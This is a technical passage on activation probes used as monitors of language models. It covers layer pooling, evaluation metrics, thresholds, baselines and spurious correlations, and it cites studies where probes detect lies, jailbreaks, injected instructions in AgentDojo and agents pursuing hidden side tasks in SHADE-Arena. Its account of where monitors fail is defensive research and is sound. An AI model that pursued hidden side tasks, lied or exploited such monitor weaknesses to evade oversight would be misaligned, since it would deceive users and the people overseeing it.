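centre of gravity = Σ_l l · s_l
```

If layers 0 to 3 have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the centre is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9. A lower centre suggests the task relies more on early layers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* cites this line of work for the view that lower layers represent syntax and higher layers represent meaning.

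Very different weights can have the same centre. It is 6 if layer 6 has all the weight, and also if layers 0 and 12 have half each. The weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's, equal weights give the larger activations ten times the influence, so it is better to normalise each layer first.

The residual stream limits what scalar mixing can do. Leaving normalisation aside, let u_k be the vector that layer k adds to the stream. Since h_l is the sum of the initial token vector h_0 and all additions up to layer l, the mix equals:

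```
h_mix = γ (h_0 + Σ_k (s_k + s_(k+1) + ... + s_L) u_k)
```

The factor in front of u_k never increases with k, so the mix can reduce the influence of late additions but cannot isolate what a middle layer added by removing what came before. Concatenation can do this because it allows negative weights. A linear probe on the mix must also use the same direction at every layer, which is a disadvantage if the property's direction changes with depth.

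In a master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) combined learned layer weights with a small MLP shared by all layers. Preiß tried 130 variants and selected two, which on average outperformed earlier probes on three hallucination benchmarks but did not transfer well from one benchmark to another.

Preiß also froze the layer weights after training on one benchmark and trained the rest of the probe on a second. This helped in some cases but not consistently, which suggests that the weights had not captured where a model generally represents hallucination.

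### Attention over layers

Attention over layers computes the weights from each input, so two texts can draw on different layers. In its simplest form, it has a query vector q and a value vector v, like the attention over tokens described earlier:

```
a_l = exp(q·h_l) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)
score = Σ_l a_l (v·h_l)
```

A more elaborate version is CLAP, which Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, designed to detect false answers. It works in these steps:

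1. Take the activation of the answer's last token at the output of every layer.
2. Reduce each activation to 128 numbers with a learned projection that all layers share.
3. Arrange the results in layer order and put an extra learned vector in front of them.
4. Pass this sequence through a small transformer with one or two layers, so that attention can combine information from different layers of the probed model.
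5. Apply a linear classifier to the output at the position of the extra vector.

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. The first column of figures below gives the difference in AUROC, multiplied by 100, between CLAP and a linear probe on the last layer. It uses greedy answers, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

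The other columns give the relative improvement in AUROC over four ways of using separate logistic-regression probes. Each figure measures transfer and is averaged over 20 pairs in which the training and test datasets differed. "Best layer" is the layer that scored highest on validation data from the training dataset.

| Model | Greedy answers, over last layer | Transfer, over last layer | Transfer, over best layer | Transfer, over most confident layer | Transfer, over majority vote |
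|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | +0.4 | +4.9% | +2.1% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | +1.4 | +0.9% | +1.4% | +1.1% | +1.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | +0.1 | +5.1% | +1.3% | −1.8% | +5.2% |
| Gemma 2B | +2.5 | +6.3% | +3.6% | +1.4% | +3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.0 | +2.4% | −1.6% | −2.2% | +5.9% |

CLAP's advantage over the last layer was only 0.1 to 2.5 points on greedy answers, but the advantage was more consistent on answers sampled at random from the model's predictions. When the training data included such sampled answers, CLAP beat the last-layer linear probe on all five models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

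Part of CLAP's benefit in transfer comes from avoiding the last layer. Probing the layer that did best on validation data reduced CLAP's advantage in four of the five models and beat CLAP in Llama 3.1. Using the most confident layer for each answer did at least as well as CLAP in two models and, judging by the published gains, better than the fixed best layer in four. Majority voting across layers was clearly worse than the best layer in Vicuna and Llama 3.1, perhaps because it counts weak layers as much as strong ones.

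These comparisons do not show whether attention causes the improvement. Suresh and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B by replacing attention with simpler ways of combining all layers. The last two columns give results for probes trained on general questions and tested on questions about which country a city is in.

| Method | Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
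|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum across layers | 4,000 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Concatenation, 256 numbers per layer | 1 million | 82.6 | 86.9 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Concatenation, full activations | 16.9 million | 83.1 | 87.1 | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| CLAP, two transformer layers | 1.1 million | 82.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

Both versions of concatenation did slightly better than CLAP on familiar questions. Suresh and colleagues report significant gains for CLAP on unfamiliar ones, but its gains over concatenation of about the same size are 0.6 and 1.4 points, with standard deviations across three seeds of 1.0 to 2.6 points. More importantly, all the transfer scores are close to chance, so none of these probes would be a useful detector for the city questions.

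Transfer was much better in Gemma 2B. A CLAP probe trained on TriviaQA scored 79.0 on the city questions, compared with 72.3 for the best single-layer probe with attention over 20 tokens. This is CLAP's best result against a strong alternative, but it comes from one pair of datasets, with standard deviations of about 4 points. The study gives good reasons to look beyond the last layer but little evidence that attention over layers is better than concatenation.

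### Pooling tokens and layers together

CLAP reads only one token, whereas the probes in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* use every token at every layer. They first combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combine these vectors across layers. A linear classifier reads the result.

The study compares three ways of combining vectors. Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum in each dimension. The scoring gate computes a weighted average:

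```
r_i = tanh(w·x_i)
a_i = exp(r_i) / Σ_k exp(r_k)
output = Σ_i a_i x_i
```

Here x_i is the activation of a token in the first stage and the summary of a layer in the second. The third method, multi-head self-attention, compares the vectors with one another before pooling them.

The parameter counts follow from the design. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has L = 28 layers and activations of d = 3,072 numbers. Including the initial token vectors, the first stage needs L + 1 = 29 gates, and the second stage needs one more. Each gate has a weight vector of length d, so the total is:

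```
(L + 2) d = 30 × 3,072 = 92,160
```

Self-attention also needs L + 2 modules. Each has three matrices that reduce the activations from d to d_inner numbers and a fourth that restores the original length. With d_inner = 96, the total is:

```
(L + 2) · 4 · d · d_inner = 30 × 4 × 3,072 × 96 = 35,389,440
```

The final linear classifier adds a few thousand parameters. The table gives F1 scores for detecting toxic or harmful prompts in two datasets, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

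| Method | Added parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 0.003 million | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 0.1 million | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

The ranking on ToxicChat was the same in two larger models. Learned combination works better than direct pooling here, especially when the training and test data come from different datasets. The gate increased the time per prompt from 26 to 31 milliseconds, and self-attention increased it to 40. When a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters ran first, the total was 100 milliseconds.

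The design does not separate the effect of layers from that of tokens, because each version uses the same method in both stages. The rise from 73.5 to 80.5 could come entirely from better weighting of tokens. Separating the two effects would require testing four probes, one for each combination of pooling method (direct or gated) over tokens and over layers. The test should also include a probe with a gate over the tokens of the best single layer.

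The study attributes the success of self-attention mainly to where it reads in the model, not to its size. But the gate reads the same activations with 1/384 of the parameters, so the further rise from 80.5 to 84.5 with self-attention must come from processing them more flexibly.

The gate's weights are also weak evidence that information about toxicity is spread over many layers. For toxic prompts, the weights were above average across layers 17 to 28, and no layer dominated. But tanh lies between −1 and 1, so one layer's weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. With 29 vectors to combine, no layer can receive more than about 21% of the total, even if it alone contains all the information the probe needs.

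### Four probes on the same six layers

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares four probes that read the same six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts to recognise statements that the model believes to be false. The parameter counts below are for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

| Probe | How it combines layers | Tokens read | Parameters |
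|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages six linear probes | One | 24,582 |
| MLPEnsemble | Averages six MLPs | One | 6,294,534 |
| EFC (early-fusion covariance) | Concatenates the layers at each token, then pools | Many | 3,178,881 |
| Axial | Alternates attention over tokens and over layers | Many | 7,347,969 |

The two ensembles leave out any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or more. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69 on balanced data, so this removes only layers where the probe has learned very little. All six layers passed, which made the rule a plain average. To score an answer, the ensembles compare the layer probabilities for two versions of it, one in which the model lies and one in which it tells the truth:

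```
score = (1/6) Σ_l [p_l(lying answer) − p_l(truthful answer)]
```

EFC reduces the joined activations to 64 numbers per token, then uses their mean and covariance, much like the covariance pooling described earlier. The axial probe is a small transformer in which tokens first attend to earlier tokens within each layer, then the six layers attend to one another at each token. For T tokens and R layers, this takes about RT² + TR² comparisons per block instead of (TR)². With 1,000 tokens and six layers, the probe makes about 6 million comparisons per block instead of 36 million.

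The main comparison used SHADE-Arena, a test in which some AI agents receive a hidden side task that the user did not request. The four probes had to detect the steps that served this task. On the larger models, their AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where EFC and the axial probe reached 0.98, MLPEnsemble 0.94 and LinearEnsemble 0.89. EFC and the axial probe were also consistently better at recognising when a hint had led a model to give an answer it did not believe.

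The two ensembles read the same activations, so the rise from 0.89 to 0.94 on Kimi K3 comes from using nonlinear probes. EFC and the axial probe process the layers jointly but also read many more tokens, and either difference could explain the further rise from 0.94 to 0.98. Comparing these four probes also doesn't show how much using six layers improves on using the best single layer.

For most of the larger models, averaging six linear probes worked almost as well as a transformer with about 300 times as many parameters. Averaging is a sensible first method to try when using several layers, provided the last token carries the relevant information.

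### The storage cost of using every layer

Researchers usually save activations before training probes, so they can try many probes without running the model again. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one activation has 3,072 numbers and takes 6,144 bytes at two bytes per number. In the table, "all layers" means 29 activations per token, including the initial token vector.

| Activations saved | One text of 1,000 tokens | 10,000 such texts |
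|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | 6 kB | 61 MB |
| All layers, last token | 178 kB | 1.8 GB |
| One layer, all tokens | 6.1 MB | 61 GB |
| Six layers, all tokens | 37 MB | 369 GB |
| All layers, all tokens | 178 MB | 1.8 TB |

Using all layers takes little memory if the probe reads only the last token, like CLAP, or uses mean pooling, since the researcher can average the tokens first and save one vector per layer. Learned attention over tokens needs every token's activations throughout training, because its weights keep changing. When Suresh and colleagues compared CLAP with attention over 20 tokens at every layer, they had to reduce the training set from 5,000 examples to 2,000 to fit the activations into memory.

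A deployed monitor doesn't have to save all of this. With the scoring gate, it can keep running sums, as it can with attention over tokens. The sums take about 178 kB for all layers, however long the text is. Self-attention compares the tokens with one another, so the monitor has to keep a reduced version of each token, and its memory use grows with the length of the text.

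## Measuring how well the probe works

A trained probe gives each text a score. To report how well the probe works, researchers summarize thousands of test scores with a few metrics, and the same probe can look excellent or useless depending on which metrics they choose.

### Accuracy, AUROC and detection rate

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the threshold and on the mix of positives and negatives in the test set. A probe that scores every positive above every negative gets only 50% on a balanced test set if the threshold is below all the scores. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, is 50% for a classifier that always guesses the larger class, but it still depends on the threshold.

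AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it weights every part of the ranking equally. An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms needs to know how the positives compare with the highest-scoring negatives. Suppose a probe for harmful requests scores 5% of harmless requests above every harmful one and the other 95% below. Its AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of the harmless requests catches no harmful ones.

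In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called MTK on Llama-2. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. Against SAA, a family of jailbreaks that adds a suffix to the request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

They also trained logistic-regression probes on four chat models and tested them on twelve families of jailbreaks. The thresholds in this table come from real user prompts, and the detection rate is the share of attacks caught:

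| Model | AUROC, mean of 12 families | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% | SAA: AUROC | SAA: detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.882 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.586 | 0.0% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% | 0.968 | 46.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% | 0.885 | 0.0% |

The probe on Vicuna has a slightly higher mean AUROC than the one on Mistral but catches about ten percentage points fewer attacks at either rate, so a reader who compared only the AUROCs would choose the worse monitor.

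The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate is closer to what an operator needs, but it describes a single threshold. A slightly different threshold can give a very different rate, as MTK's jump from 11.4% to 100% shows. An average over many kinds of positives can also hide a complete failure on one of them, such as SAA on Llama-2. And if researchers choose the threshold from the test scores, they are assuming that the operator already knows the right threshold for new traffic.

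A compromise is partial AUROC, which measures the ranking only at low false positive rates. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing filters, uses rates up to 2% and rescales the result so that a score of 0.5 still means chance performance.

### Setting a threshold

The usual way to set the threshold requires only negative examples. The operator chooses an acceptable false positive rate, scores a validation set of harmless texts, and sets the threshold so that this share of them scores above it. With 1,000 texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is just below the tenth-highest score.

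This works while new harmless texts get scores like those of the validation texts. Suppose the scores of negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores of positives have mean 3 and the same spread, and the operator sets a threshold of 1.645 for a false positive rate of 5%. Then the traffic changes, and every score moves by the same amount:

| Change in all scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Detection rate |
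|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 5.0% | 91% |
| +0.6 | 0.983 | 14.8% | 97% |
| −0.6 | 0.983 | 1.2% | 77% |

AUROC stays the same because it compares positives only with negatives from the same traffic. The scores move past the threshold, which stays at 1.645.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this drift on real prompts. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, the linear probes flagged between 12.4% and 19.8% of the harmless ones. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. The probes had been trained on other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so the thresholds were too low. When they set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead, the false positive rate returned to about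 5%, but mean detection on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%.

The default threshold of 0.5 is not always the best choice either. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets held out from training. On the held-out data, a threshold of 0.01 gave the best F1 score, 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5.

#### How many negatives a threshold needs

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks how many negatives an operator needs before trusting a threshold. The most cautious choice is the highest score among m independent negatives. If new negatives come from the same distribution, the chance that more than a share α of them will exceed this threshold is at most:

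```
(1 − α)^m
```

If a probe's true false positive rate is 5%, the operator needs to test it on at least 59 independent negative examples to keep the chance of seeing no false positives below 5%. The operator needs 299 if the rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

With few negatives, this caution makes the probe miss more positives. On high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues' data, Gao had 69 negatives for calibration, so the threshold for a 5% false positive rate had to be the highest of their scores. At that threshold, the probe flagged only 1.0% of the negatives in the test set and caught 50% of the positives, although its AUROC was 0.945. A test with web-browsing agents had only 23 independent negatives, too few for any threshold to meet the requirement, even for a false positive rate of 10%.

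Examples from the same task are not independent, and operators usually care about how many tasks raise false alarms. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate per check raises at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks with ten independent checks, by the formula given earlier for the maximum over tokens. Gao therefore counted alarms per task on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. Each task had up to ten attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 tasks in which an attempt went wrong. Another probe's threshold was meant to give false alarms on 10% of tasks but gave them on 18.7%. A rate that high would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, so the distribution had probably shifted.

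### Rare positives

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common positives are:

```
precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)
```

Here π is the share of positives in the traffic, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate.

Suppose one text in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 95% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million texts, the probe correctly flags 95 of the 100 harmful texts and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%.

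Detecting more of the harmful texts would barely raise precision, which would still be only 1.0% if the probe caught all 100. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise precision to 49%. But by the formula above, an operator could be confident of a rate that low only after testing the probe on about 30,000 independent harmless texts with no false alarms. Few probe studies have test sets that large.

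On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the same probe has a precision of 99%. McKenzie and colleagues used balanced test sets, as did Tyagi and Heimersheim, but the two teams reported AUROC and the detection rate at 1% false positives, which don't depend on the balance. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on it. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a random ranking gets an area equal to the share of positives in the data, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.0001 in the example.

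As the first stage of a cascade, this probe would pass on about 1% of the traffic. Harmful texts would be 94 times as common in that portion as in the traffic overall.

### What to compare a score with

Belinkov asks whether a probing result of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on what simpler or stronger methods achieve on the same examples, and each comparison rules out a different explanation:

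| Comparator | What the probe's advantage over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority class | The score comes from unequal classes |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | The score arises without any link between activations and labels |
| The same model with random weights | The input and the architecture suffice, without anything the model learned |
| A prompted language model | Asking a model about the text works just as well |
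| A fine-tuned classifier | A classifier trained on the same texts works just as well |

For its shuffled-label baseline, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels but leaves the activations and test labels unchanged. Balanced accuracy should then be close to 50%. A text-only baseline is also essential for finding dataset artefacts, and a control task shows how easily the probe memorises.

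#### Random weights

Alain and Bengio's result with digits has a parallel in text. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word, using an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. The probe predicted each word's part of speech in one task and chose from 1,327 finer grammatical categories in the other. With all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, its accuracy on an untrained LSTM was within 3 percentage points of the best trained model for parts of speech and within 8 for the finer categories.

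Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with which combinations. Two further results support this. Probes could identify neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. With 1% of the labelled sentences, too few to memorise many combinations, the probe on the untrained network did worse than the probes on every trained network, and worse than a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. The accuracy of the random-weight baseline therefore depends on how much data the probe gets, so researchers should use the same amount to train the probes on both networks.

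Probes on a model with random weights score near chance on some tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four types of probe to separate true from false statements about which class an animal belongs to. On Llama-3.1-8B, their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four reached 1.0 with the trained weights. Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction comes from training. The test shows that the probes needed something the model had learned, but it covers only one topic, and training could have produced a feature other than truth that separates these statements.

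#### Prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers

The random-weight baseline matters most to a scientist, but an operator needs to know whether another monitor would do better. That depends heavily on how much work went into the other monitor. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, probes detected harmful requests better than three prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, but the paper used one system prompt with little optimisation. McKenzie and colleagues tried many prompt templates for each model and found that Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had a higher AUROC than their probes. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) also regard asking the model directly as a strong baseline when computation is not a constraint.

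Comparisons between probes and fine-tuned classifiers also need care. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse than the probes, perhaps because of poor training settings. Their probes overtook the best prompted model after training on examples from the test sources, but no fine-tuned model was trained on those examples, so the experiment does not show which kind of monitor benefits more from them. Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

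### When stronger baselines changed the conclusion

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Some of these features respond to recognisable concepts, so researchers hoped that probes built on them would need less data and generalise better. Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for such probes in an early comparison on a single dataset.

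*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, on topics ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. It mainly used last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes applied L1 logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the classes. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including L2 logistic regression and an MLP.

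For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC twice, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test AUROC of the two picks. The difference measures what a researcher gains from having SAE probes available. Validation scores are unreliable when the data is mislabelled or shifted, so in those cases they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

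| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Picked on 14 datasets, slight average loss |
| Scarcity | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with changes such as translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

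Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for the source of the earlier positive result from Bricken and colleagues, who had taken each SAE feature's maximum over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. Adding attention probes, which also use every token, to the baselines reduced the share to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from the extra tokens.

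The study covers the SAEs available in early 2025, and its results do not rule out that SAEs help on particular tasks. On a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, for example, one SAE feature judged the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression did.

### Confidence intervals

If a probe catches 95 of 100 positives, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%. If it flags 2 of 200 negatives, the interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. In a million texts that are nearly all harmless, that range corresponds to roughly 1,000 to 36,000 false alarms.

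Researchers often use a bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for AUROC. They sample with replacement from the test set to make a new one of the same size, then recompute the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. To compare two probes, they should score both on each resampled test set and compute the interval for the difference, because the same examples tend to be difficult for both.

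When test examples are resampled to compute a confidence interval, related examples have to stay together. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* recommends resampling whole episodes of a robot's behaviour instead of single steps. In *CyberCane*, where many test emails were rewrites of the same original, keeping the rewrites together made the intervals about twice as wide as standard ones.

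An uncertainty interval covers only the variation that the researchers resampled. McKenzie and colleagues' error bars come from three training runs, so they show the effect of the random seed but not of the choice of test conversations. Tehabsim and colleagues resampled prompts within twelve attack families, so their intervals do not cover other families. The choice of training examples can matter even more. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's stored examples, its detection rate for the same SAA prompts on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

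### Choices made on the test set

Choosing the pooling rule or the seed on the test set, as well as the layer, inflates the AUROC further. With 32 layers, five pooling rules and ten seeds, there are 1,600 candidates. If they are all equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the expected inflation is more than three standard deviations of the error, compared with about two for the layers alone. With a standard deviation of 0.01, this adds over 0.03 to the AUROC. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates but in proportion to the error, so it is largest on small test sets, where the error is largest.

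A single published score can result from many such choices. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. It chose the best layer for each of the six datasets by AUROC on a single dataset, then tested the six selected probes further. Selecting probes this way inflates their scores on the dataset used to choose them, but not on data that played no part in the choice.

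The choice of random seed can also affect a probe's score. The published version of MTK has a fixed seed for each model, which determines the stored examples, the sampled attacks and part of the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues ran 50 seeds, and the published seed had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but a user who draws new examples should expect a lower score. The Gemini study kept the best of 100 seeds, but chose them on validation data.

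When there are too few positives for a validation set, researchers can fix choices such as the layer in advance. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this for their Gemma probes, using the layer from a study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

### What to demand of a reported score

A reader who wants to rely on a probe should look for these details:

- the share of positives in the test set and the share expected in use
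- the number of independent positives and negatives, with a confidence interval that keeps related examples together
- the data that determined the threshold, and the false positive rate it then produced on different, realistic traffic
- the detection rate for each kind of positive, not only the average
- comparators that had the same training examples and similar effort in tuning or prompting
- how many layers, seeds and pooling rules the researchers tried, and on which data they chose among them

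Gao distinguishes three claims about a probe, each requiring different evidence. To show that a property is accessible in the activations, researchers only need the probe to rank held-out examples well. To show that the probe adds something, they also need a strong comparator with access to the same text at the same moment. To show that the probe works as an alarm, they need a threshold fixed in advance, enough positives and negatives to test it, and the error rates it produced. In Gao's four test cases, two probes met the standard for adding something and none met the standard for an alarm.

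## How a probe learns the wrong property

A probe can rank held-out examples almost perfectly and still detect a confounder instead of the target property. The loss depends only on how well the probe's scores match the labels, so training gives weight to any direction that predicts the labels. If the harmful requests in a dataset are mostly long and the harmless ones mostly short, a direction that tracks length lowers the loss, as does one that tracks harm. The link between length and harm is then a spurious correlation, an association between a confounder and the label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere.

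### A worked example with two features

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, t and c. The number t represents the target property and averages +1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones. The number c represents a confounder and averages +3 when the confounder is present and −3 when it is absent. Both have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, the confounder is present in every positive example and no negative ones.

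The class means differ by 2 in t and by 6 in c, and the noise is the same in both, so LDA gives weights proportional to (1, 3). With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction. The accuracy on training-like data follows from the distribution of the score:

```
score = t + 3c
mean score of a positive example:   1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10
standard deviation of the score:    √(1² + 3²) = 3.16
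share of positives above 0:         Φ(10 / 3.16) = 99.9%
```

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The negative examples mirror the positive ones, so the overall accuracy is also 99.9%.

If the confounder is reversed in new data, so that it is absent from positives and present in negatives, the mean score of a positive example becomes 1 − 9 = −8, and only Φ(−8 / 3.16) = 0.6% of the examples are classified correctly. If the confounder is independent of the label, it agrees with the label in half of the examples, so accuracy is the average of 99.9% and 0.6%, or about 50%.

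| Confounder and target | Accuracy with weights (1, 3) | Accuracy using t alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree, as in training | 99.9% | 84% |
| Independent | 50% | 84% |
| Always disagree | 0.6% | 84% |

The confounder's weight and value are both three times as large as the target's, so the confounder accounts for nine tenths of the average score in training. Adding the target barely improves accuracy, since a probe on c alone would already reach 99.87%.

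The same thing happens during training if logistic regression starts with all weights at zero. Every predicted probability is then 0.5, so the first update changes the weights in proportion to the differences between the class means, which are in the ratio 1 to 3. The confounder soon brings most predictions close to their labels, and the remaining errors are too small to add much weight to the target. A strong L2 penalty doesn't help, because it moves the weight vector's direction towards the difference between the class means, which is also (1, 3).

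A probe can learn the confounder even when its correlation with the target is imperfect. If the two disagree in 5% of the training examples, the LDA weights change to about (1, 1), because c now varies much more within each class. The difference-of-means weights change only to (1, 2.7). But even the LDA probe classifies only 8% of examples correctly when the confounder is reversed, because c is still three times as large as t.

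### Using a confounder when the target is enough

In this example, the confounder improves training accuracy. One might hope that a probe would leave it alone if the target feature could classify every example by itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other features even then. Their result rests on these assumptions:

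- The activations are fixed and centred on zero, and the target property and the other features occupy separate dimensions.
- The target's dimensions alone separate the classes perfectly with a flat surface.
- Take the best probe that uses only those dimensions. Among the examples closest to its boundary, the other features separate the classes too.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

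Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the other features. Rotating the clean probe's weight vector by a small angle θ towards them multiplies the target's contribution to the score by cos θ, or about 1 − θ²/2, and adds an amount proportional to θ from the other features. When θ is small, θ² is much smaller than θ, so the gain exceeds the loss and the examples nearest the boundary move further from it. All other examples were already further away, so for a small enough θ the rotated probe has a larger margin than the clean one.

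Suppose the positive examples have activations (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), the negative examples have activations (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5), and the first number represents the target property. A probe that uses only the first number classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1. The probe with the largest margin, 1.12, has weights proportional to (1, 0.5), so it also uses the second number. Its weights would be the same if 99% of the positives were at (3, −0.5), where the second number counts toward the wrong class, because the margin depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. In that case, a difference-of-means probe would also use the second number, but with a negative weight.

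The theorem does not give the size of the extra weight, and a small one may do no harm. It also does not cover probes that do not maximise the margin, such as those with a strong penalty. But assuming separate dimensions strengthens the result, because real activations mix features, which makes a clean probe harder to find.

Kumar and colleagues tested a method that removes a property from a trained model's activations by repeatedly fitting a linear probe for the property and removing the probe's direction. One model predicted whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", which are common in contradictions. The final classifier had been trained not to use negation, so removing it should not have affected accuracy. But accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data, which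 suggests that the probes' directions also contained features the classifier needed. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to chance even without a correlation, so repeated removal does some damage regardless, but it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger.

A probe can score well for a property that is missing from the activations. If the target label agrees with some other property in 80% of the examples, a probe that detects only the other property is 80% accurate. Kumar and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a model to hide negation from a probe. The probe's accuracy levelled off above 50%, and it stayed higher when the negation label agreed more often with the other property's label.

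### Which feature wins

When two features predict the label equally well, which one the probe follows depends largely on how much each one shifts the activations. Researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with 37 text features, including language, formality and lying. They trained linear probes on texts in which two of the features always went together. For example, they trained a probe to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it followed the language or the kind of text.

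For each of 663 pairs of features, researchers averaged the probe's raw scores on the two kinds of conflicting text. They then gave each feature a single strength score, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two features' scores matched the measured average as closely as possible. When they left out each pair in turn and predicted its result from the rest, they correctly identified the winning feature for 96.5% of pairs.

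A short derivation shows why one number per feature can be enough. Suppose the average activation is m, one feature adds +a or −a, and the other adds +b or −b. The probe uses the difference of the class means:

```
mean of the first class:       m + a + b
mean of the second class:      m − a − b
direction of the probe:        a + b
text with conflicting values:  m + a − b
score relative to m:           (a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²
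```

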